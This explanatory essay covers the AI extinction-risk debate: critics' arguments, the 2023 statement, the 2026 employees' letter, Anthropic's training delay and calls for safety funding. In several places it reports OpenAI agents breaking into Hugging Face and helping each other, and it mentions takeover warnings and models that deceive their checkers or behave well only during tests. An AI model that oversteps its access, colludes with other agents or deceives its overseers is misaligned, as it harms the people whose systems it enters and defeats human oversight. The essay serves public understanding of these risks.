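When Ng compared evil AI with overpopulation on Mars in 2015, he guessed that the danger might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, according to Splinter. In an answer reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he called himself "wildly optimistic" about a society built on machine intelligence. At a conference that Fortune (2016) covered, he said he did not mind if others formed committees on the danger of AI, but he would not want to join one.

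Few people would now defend an estimate of thousands of years, and Ng no longer argues mainly that the danger is far off. In December 2023 he addressed a US Senate forum whose other participants included Bengio and Russell. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said that he could see no plausible path to extinction, and he estimated the risk over the next 100 years by multiplying three probabilities.

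| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading systems fail to identify and stop it | 1 in 100 |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

Ng presented this as an illustration and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. The method is good because it shows exactly where people disagree. He was also right that researchers need something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions". That criticism applies equally to lists of worried or calm laureates.

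His numbers are harder to defend. He supported the first estimate by saying that AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The Hugging Face agents apparently knew something similar and broke in anyway. The second estimate depends on other AI systems raising the alarm, but the Hugging Face agents helped each other. If one system became dangerous because of a training method that every company used, the others might have the same flaw. Changing the second estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 would raise the overall estimate to 1 in 200,000.

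That is still tiny, but Ng also leaves out the chance that his estimate is wrong. Suppose he is 99 percent sure of it and allows a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 5 percent, the median answer in Grace's surveys. His overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000 (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.05), which is roughly 5,000 times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that he has misunderstood the problem. A forecast of near-certain doom should also move towards the middle once the forecaster admits that it might be wrong.

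Ng thinks exaggerated fear of AI does harm because it discourages students from entering the field and distracts politicians from products that are already risky. He also told the Senate that large companies were interested in "hyping up fear" to win regulations that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, while charities could raise money to fight dangers they had made up. A licensing scheme could indeed cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google.

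Andrew Ng repeated the charge in September 2026, calling the AI extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng saw the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a publicity campaign, but that the outlet's own reporting had found imitation rather than coordination.

LeCun's explanation is nearly the opposite. He calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. Both explanations could be true of different people, but neither bears on whether the danger is real. Company motives also do little to explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google before giving them, or Russell, who was asking what would happen if AI succeeded long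 before there was an AI industry to protect. Ng himself runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, which he says such rules would hurt.

### Etzioni's poll of eminent researchers

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. He gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never.

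Etzioni reported the result in MIT Technology Review under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked the experts whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worried researchers as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same figures would support the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that if people should ignore a danger because it is more than 25 years away, they should have ignored climate change too.

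They were right about this, because when to start depends on how long preparation will take, as with Russell's asteroid. The World Economic Forum article had argued that making advanced AI safe would probably take several decades of research.

Dafoe and Russell were less convincing when they cited a rival survey, in which Bostrom had polled the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. But only 29 had replied, and the 15 percent included outcomes that were merely bad on balance. Etzioni's poll had a better response rate and gave a fair picture of what the fellows expected, though it was not a poll about danger. The two surveys hardly conflict. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, noted that a detailed comparison had found similar results on timing.

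Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed their agreement that scientists should assess the risk using data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the point about preparing early, except to say that they differed on the details and that "time will tell".

He came closer to an answer in a 2020 essay for the same magazine, which proposed watching for early signs of human-level AI, as miners once watched canaries for signs of gas. His canaries included self-driving cars and AI doctors. The plan is sensible if the signs appear long before the danger and people act on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that self-driving cars are now safer than human drivers.

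Etzioni's own institute provided an example of how little warning there may be. In 2016 it held a contest for programs that answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, and no entry scored 60 percent. By 2019 its own program scored above 90 percent. It is too early to judge the fellows' forecast of "more than 25 years", which means after 2041.

### Resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument does not depend on AI remaining weak. They expect its effects to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

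Medicine is one of their examples. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds the drug. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the delay but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They see the same two mistakes across the whole debate. Some people assume superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view Kapoor and colleagues find among both AI executives and the industry's fiercest critics. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from change.

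They want many defences against AI's risks, with alignment as only one of them, and say that resilience is the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it. A hospital is more resilient, for example, if it has backups that an intruder cannot reach. They emphasise resilience because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. Aligning one company's model does not stop a criminal from downloading another, but the hospital's backups help whichever model the criminal uses.

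This is the most persuasive of the critics' positions, because advances in AI do not refute it. The group also plans to keep testing its assumptions. It takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and runs trials to test it. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the papers its agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones, which would explain why AI can solve a famous math problem and still write poor research papers.

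However, their argument about slow institutions applies better to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A hospital must approve a new AI system before doctors can use it, but the agents that entered Hugging Face did so without approval. Resilience also depends on somebody being left to recover, so it is an excellent defence against power cuts and stolen data but a much weaker one against a permanent loss of control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that superintelligence would be too different from earlier technologies for such comparisons to be safe, and that progress on alignment is urgent.

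### Safety work the critics support

All of these critics support work that safety researchers would recognise as safety research. Etzioni's contribution goes back to 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote about making autonomous software safe.

| Critic | Rejects | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Extinction warnings | Fixed guardrails and secure test environments |
| Ng | Extinction warnings, and rules based on a model's size | Rules for particular uses of AI, and public money for measuring its risks |
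| Etzioni | The idea that experts see superintelligence as a threat | Safe autonomous software, and a watch for early signs of human-level AI |
| Kapoor and colleagues | The belief that superintelligence will sweep all obstacles aside | Resilience, with alignment as one defence among several |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that there are "many real risks".

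They do not all agree about slowing AI development. Ng's newsletter recommends better software engineering and safety practices instead of a pause. Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

Ng's proposals are the most detailed. In 2023 he asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how likely various AI disasters are, and to make the largest AI platforms open their records to researchers and journalists. He wanted governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying technology. He said regulating large AI models made as little sense as regulating powerful motors, which can drive either a car or a weapons factory.

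The comparison works for harm that people do with a finished product. But Ng counted a model that engineers are still testing in a data centre as technology rather than an application. His rules for applications would therefore not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which ran on models that OpenAI had not yet released.

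## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the people who build AI

The best-known of the warnings that LeCun and Ng reject is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies have all continued to build more powerful AI.

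### Why the statement was so short

The center believed that people who worried about AI's worst risks often kept quiet. Its preamble to the statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about them. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risks seriously. A worried professor may suspect that her colleagues worry too, but still hesitate to speak if she thinks they would find it embarrassing. A public list of names removes that doubt. In its forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the center said it hoped to move the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

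A short text also gave people less to disagree about. In March 2023, Bengio and Elon Musk had signed a letter asking for a pause in training the largest AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then". He could still sign the extinction statement, which was a single sentence and did not mention a pause.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also signed, as did Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the standard deep learning textbook with Bengio, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning. Other signatories were David Silver, a leading scientist behind AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked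 on every version of OpenAI's GPT. Company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei signed as well.

LeCun and the leaders of Meta did not sign the statement. Richard Sutton, Barto's co-author, is also not on the center's list of notable signatories. In 2015, he had compared controlling intelligent machines to slavery.

### What a signature meant

Everyone who signed the one-sentence statement agreed that AI might cause human extinction and that the world should make reducing this risk a priority. The statement did not cover how likely extinction was, when it might happen, how AI would cause it or what anyone should do. A researcher could sign whether they put the risk at half a percent over two centuries or 50 percent within ten years. The statement was acceptable both to people who wanted to ban advanced AI and to people who wanted to be the first to build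 it.

The word "alongside" is vague too. A city council can list both potholes and flood defences as priorities without thinking that potholes are as dangerous as floods. The center's press release went further than the statement, with a headline that put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added that AI needed as much effort as the world had put into preventing nuclear war. Some signatories surely agreed with him, but a signature on the statement isn't evidence that the signer did.

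The signatories of the 2015 open letter asked for research but did not mention danger. The 2023 statement is about the risk of extinction and does not mention research. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both, so they are on record as calling for research and as warning of extinction. Signing only one is weaker evidence that someone wants research because of the risk of extinction.

### How the sentence did in polls

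In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the same sentence, and 70 percent agreed with it. When a student association at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both results. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap between samples this large, but the two groups differ in so many ways, including age and education, that the reason for the gap is unknown.

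The 70 percent figure probably overstates how much voters cared. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and these voters didn't have to say what the world should do less of in exchange. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans rated all 13 of the listed AI problems as important.

Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 93 percent agreed with the sentence before the talk and 96 percent agreed after it. These high figures are consistent with growing public concern, as Kestin and Soares say, but the two also acknowledge that people who attend a talk with that title are a poor sample of the public.

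Among the 15 audience members who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate of the risk after the talk, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, and the newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the results fit the small experiment in which Field gave researchers short warnings to read and found no clear change. Arguments about extinction may persuade newcomers more easily than people who have already made up their minds.

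The polls make the statement weaker evidence of expert judgment. If most voters agree with it without any technical knowledge, an expert may have signed it after years of thought or out of the same general unease that voters feel.

### Why they keep building it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he keeps building AI despite thinking it might kill everyone. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that "would not have been treatable even fifty years ago". He argues that if he stopped, people would lose those benefits or authoritarian governments would build the technology instead.

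He also thinks developers can change the chance of an AI disaster. As Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the danger depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a careful company can do more good by taking part than by staying out. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice.

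This probably happens, since companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20 percent without Anthropic. Its example might make other companies more careful and cut the chance to 15 percent, but its competition might also leave everyone less time to prepare and add six points, bringing the total to 21. Amodei writes that the company's record "validates the overall strategy", but the record is evidence only that rivals copied some practices, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

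Another weakness of the argument about rivals is that every company can use it. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have the same reason to hurry.

Amodei is also more confident than some of his own staff. He writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He said the company was doing what it could but had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei is describing what good choices could achieve, while Hubinger is describing what anyone currently knows how to do. But Amodei's case for building AI depends on somebody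 learning how to align a superintelligence in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

Altman and Hassabis have more briefly expressed both optimism and concern. According to a headline carried by ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Altman announced that the singularity had arrived and was "awesome for the world". That same week, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to "harden around these new capability levels". Hassabis, who had said by 2015 that AI "could be world changing", signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction risk. In 2026 he called for an international standards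 body to help set protocols for new models, an idea endorsed by Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

### Publicity and favourable rules

Critics such as Ng say the companies spread fear to win rules that favour them. VandeHei and Allen report the further charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations.

The usual reply is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Hinton had just left Google, Bengio and Russell were professors, and so were the specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology who signed with them. This refutes the idea that company publicists invented the risk of extinction, since the list would include some of the field's most eminent researchers even without the signatories from companies.

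Even if the professors signed sincerely, the executives may not have. Some of the prominent scientists on the list were also company employees, including Silver at DeepMind and Sutskever at OpenAI. People without shares in AI companies can have other interests, such as research grants, public attention or a wish to have been right. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it needs donors to believe those risks are real.

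The executives' actions are better evidence of their motives than the names of their co-signers, but that evidence is mixed. Altman often called for regulation in 2023, yet DW reported that he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the European Union's proposed AI rules, before partly retreating. He seems to want regulation in general more than any particular rule. Amodei has become more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls "not enough" and asked for binding regulation like that for aviation. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company's support for them can't show whether it is motivated by safety or commercial interest.

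The charge that these warnings are publicity is less plausible for employees. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives soften their language in public while admitting to fear in private. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior employees presumably also own the most shares, which could make their motives suspect. But VandeHei and Allen had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly "spooked", and it is unlikely that all of them were pretending.

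Sincere people can be wrong. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to join the companies trying to build it, and those who also fear it may prefer Anthropic, which has always advertised its caution. The fear inside these companies therefore partly results from whom they hire. Insiders see models before the public does, so their views on how fast AI is improving carry more weight than their views on extinction.

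### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

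The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown to exist in case AI systems took over AI research and progress outran people's ability to control it. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although many reports, including ABC13 Houston's, described their request as a call for a slowdown. They said that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, although his argument for building AI helps sustain this race. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, which was a change for Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

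Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the first day's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

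Overall, about 4 percent signed. The other 96 percent are not necessarily opponents, since they include sales staff, lawyers and people who never saw the letter. Half of these signatures came from one company, so they do not show that "the people who build AI" as a group want to slow its development. The letter's best evidence is the seniority of its signatories, because the people who direct the research know most about how close it is to being automated.

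Some signatories still sound enthusiastic about AI in their personal comments on Pacing the Frontier (2026). Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with "immense benefit and immense risk". An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy told fellow enthusiasts that he stood with them on "eliminating death and disease" and would fight any permanent pause. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now says "I kind of wish it was harder".

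Soares thought the letter was far too soft. It opens with the prospect of a "dramatically better future", which he called a strange way to describe a technology that experts give anything from a 2 percent to a 90 percent chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the letter is vague on purpose, because fewer people would have signed a plainer one. The employees made a specific request but left out the word "extinction". The center had made the same kind of compromise in 2023, when it stated the danger plainly without asking for any specific action.

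Soares is right that nobody would drive across such a bridge, but drivers can usually go another way. No single authority can close every AI laboratory the way one can close a bridge, and the employees wanted governments to start solving that problem.

### Christiano's warning and Anthropic's delay

Paul Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported. By November he thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

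His warning will be hard to check because he said only that a takeover was possible. If people are still in charge at the end of 2027, he may have been wrong, or they may have been lucky or careful. His prediction of very rapid progress in the meantime will be easier to check.

Amodei shares much of his former co-author's alarm but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He also thought researchers could now make better use of extra time. He compared studying the alignment of the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", whereas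 researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. This reasonably explains why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 and wants one now, but it also means that preparations for a slowdown should have been made before he thought one worthwhile.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model from theft. No incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

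Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model how quickly AI might improve, gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect can be this small because the delay holds up only one stage of work at one company, while other research and other companies continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China.

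Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI for 14 days after training it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the lower end of what Amodei wants all companies to do, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had said that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. These estimates come from a single model of AI progress and may be well off.

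The mathematician Olle Häggström was less polite. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

The delay is also hard to interpret as evidence about motives. Giving up six weeks in a close race looks like a sacrifice, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion. One day's trading can have many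 causes, but the rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

### How freely insiders can speak

This testimony is worth less if employees can't say what they think. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

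The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what the rules allowed. An AI company has good reasons to guard some information, including details about the security of its models. But both accounts can be partly true. Even if the researchers broke a rule, their colleagues may have learned to be more careful about talking to evaluators, which would make silence from OpenAI's staff weaker evidence that they are calm.

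OpenAI endorsed the July letter the day it came out, so the 350 signatures from its employees don't show that they feel free to speak. Hubinger and Marks went further when they publicly agreed with Coxon while still working for Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive also warns of serious risks, so an employee who does the same isn't contradicting him. Hubinger took more of a chance when he added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

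## What scientists have asked for, from research money to a ban

Yoshua Bengio's name is on five requests that are much more specific than the 2015 letter or the 2023 sentence about extinction. Between March 2023 and October 2026, he and other scientists asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a third of AI research budgets for safety, work on an agreed list of safety problems, a prohibition on superintelligence, and an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems. All except the prohibition include more safety research, and the prohibition would end only if such research succeeded.

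| Request | What the scientists wanted | Well-known backers | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Heads of the leading AI companies, except Musk |
| *Science* article, May 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety, and binding rules | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Not open for signature |
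| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More research on an agreed list of problems | Bengio, Russell, Zhang, staff of the big American labs | Not open for signature |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Heads of the leading AI companies |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | More safety research, stronger containment and an international body | Bengio, Hinton | Yann LeCun |

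### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies. If they did not agree quickly, governments were to impose one. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

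The signatories would have let companies keep selling and improving their existing models. They asked for public money for technical safety research and looked forward to "a long AI summer" in which society enjoyed what the field had already built. They also pointed out that society had stopped other technologies, such as human cloning. The cloning precedent is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone stood to make billions from cloning people or feared that a rival country would do it first.

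The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Bengio and Russell signed, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. This made it easy to question the signatories' motives. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that OpenAI had the strongest model, so halting work on stronger ones would give other companies time to catch up, including some where signatories worked. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, that same year.

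Spinellis is right that OpenAI would have lost most from the pause, but the leader loses most from any limit on the most powerful models. Rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 during the pause but not passed it. The main drawback is that several companies might have been level when the six months ended and then raced harder. The signatories' answer was that everyone was supposed to be following the protocols by then.

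That answer required researchers to solve in six months a problem they still have not solved. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether technical work could fundamentally solve the main safety problems in time. A pause until powerful systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt might have lasted years, and far fewer people might have signed a letter asking for that.

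The leading companies kept training more powerful models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly think they may have to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would risk falling behind its competitors. The 2023 signatories had tried to avoid this problem by asking everyone to stop together, but they could not make anyone agree. Anthropic delayed a model in November 2026, but it acted alone and promised a delay of only six weeks.

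### A third of the money

*Science* published the article by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors on 20 May 2024, the day before a government summit on AI safety in Seoul. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Building reliably safe AI will require breakthroughs on some of the problems they wanted this money to address. A capable system may give false answers that convince the people checking it, and training that rewards convincing answers would then reward deception. Systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and engineers know little about how large models reach their decisions. Bengio and colleagues also asked for ways to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

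The other problems are about limiting the damage if the breakthroughs do not come. Developers need better tests for dangerous abilities, because a test can reveal such an ability but cannot reliably rule it out. A model that fails a hacking test 50 times may succeed when somebody words the task differently or gives the model better tools. Developers also need to know whether a model would use such an ability, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Finally, society needs defences against people who misuse AI.

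Bengio and colleagues argue that simply making models bigger will not solve these problems, though it has solved many others. Some may get worse, since a more capable system is better at exploiting weaknesses in how people supervise it. A company therefore has to pay for safety research separately, and competition discourages this. If it takes the time to make a system safe, a rival that accepts more risk may overtake it. The company also collects the profits from a powerful system while other people bear much of the harm.

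Safety research also helps companies that did not pay for it. For this reason, scientists from China and the West have called AI safety a global public good, as in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Suppose a method of detecting deceptive models would cost $100 million to develop and save each of five companies $40 million. The industry would save $200 million, but no company would spend $100 million to save $40 million. Three of them could share the cost and each save more than it spent, but each would rather wait for the others to pay. If the method also saved the public $1 billion, that saving would not appear in any company's accounts.

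This argument applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions and do not make things up, so companies have good reason to pay for research that makes products more reliable. They have much less reason to study failures that would mainly hurt outsiders or might not appear for years, which are the failures that worry Bengio and Hinton most.

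### How much research is about safety

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They ask for at least 33 percent of AI research budgets to go to safety.

If safety's share of the money were also 2 percent, a company with a $1 billion research budget would spend $20 million on it. To reach one-third without increasing the budget, the company would have to spend $333 million, nearly 17 times as much. If it kept spending $980 million on other research, it would need $490 million for safety, more than 24 times the original amount.

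These figures are rough because the number of papers is a poor guide to spending. One big training run can cost more than hundreds of academic papers, which suggests that safety gets an even smaller share of the money than of the papers. But companies also do safety work they never publish, and the requested third covers ethical use as well as safety, which may be broader than what the estimate counts. The estimate is also more than two years old, and safety research may have grown faster than the rest of the field since then. Even if safety's share were now 10 percent, though, it would have to more than triple to reach a third.

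Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of the *Science* article, said that AI labs spend far less on safety than on making systems more capable, and that a third should be the minimum. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget at the time, $10 million, with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The FDA needs a larger budget because it oversees most of what Americans eat and every medicine they take, but a ratio of 670 to 1 is hard to defend for a technology that the government considered risky enough to need an institute.

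The one-third share can be criticized as arbitrary, because Bengio and colleagues do not derive it from any estimate of what the research would cost. They call it "comparable" to spending on capabilities, although capabilities could still get twice as much. Companies could also meet the target by relabelling spending. For example, training a chatbot to give accurate answers makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count the whole cost as safety research. A sudden seventeenfold increase in safety funding would not produce seventeen times as many good researchers.

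The article's best reply is that people have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, so more money has a good chance of producing progress. With a fixed share, safety funding also grows automatically whenever a company spends more on capabilities. The objections are good reasons to phase in the increase and have outsiders check what counts as safety, but much weaker reasons to stay near 2 percent.

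Some of the scientists who asked for this money were also optimistic about AI. Another co-author, Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, said "we need more research on AI, not less". Philip Torr of Oxford believed the benefits would outweigh the downsides "if we tread carefully", and Dawn Song of Berkeley called rapid progress in AI both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk for mankind.

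Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. To address disagreement about how fast AI would improve, they proposed rules that take effect when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts about language models could accept such rules without giving up much, since the rules would have little effect if he were right.

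Russell expected companies to complain that regulation stifles innovation, and replied that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. The comparison is imperfect, because health inspectors already know how to recognize unsafe food. Working out how to recognize dangerous AI is part of the research Russell and his co-authors wanted funded.

### The research agenda from Singapore

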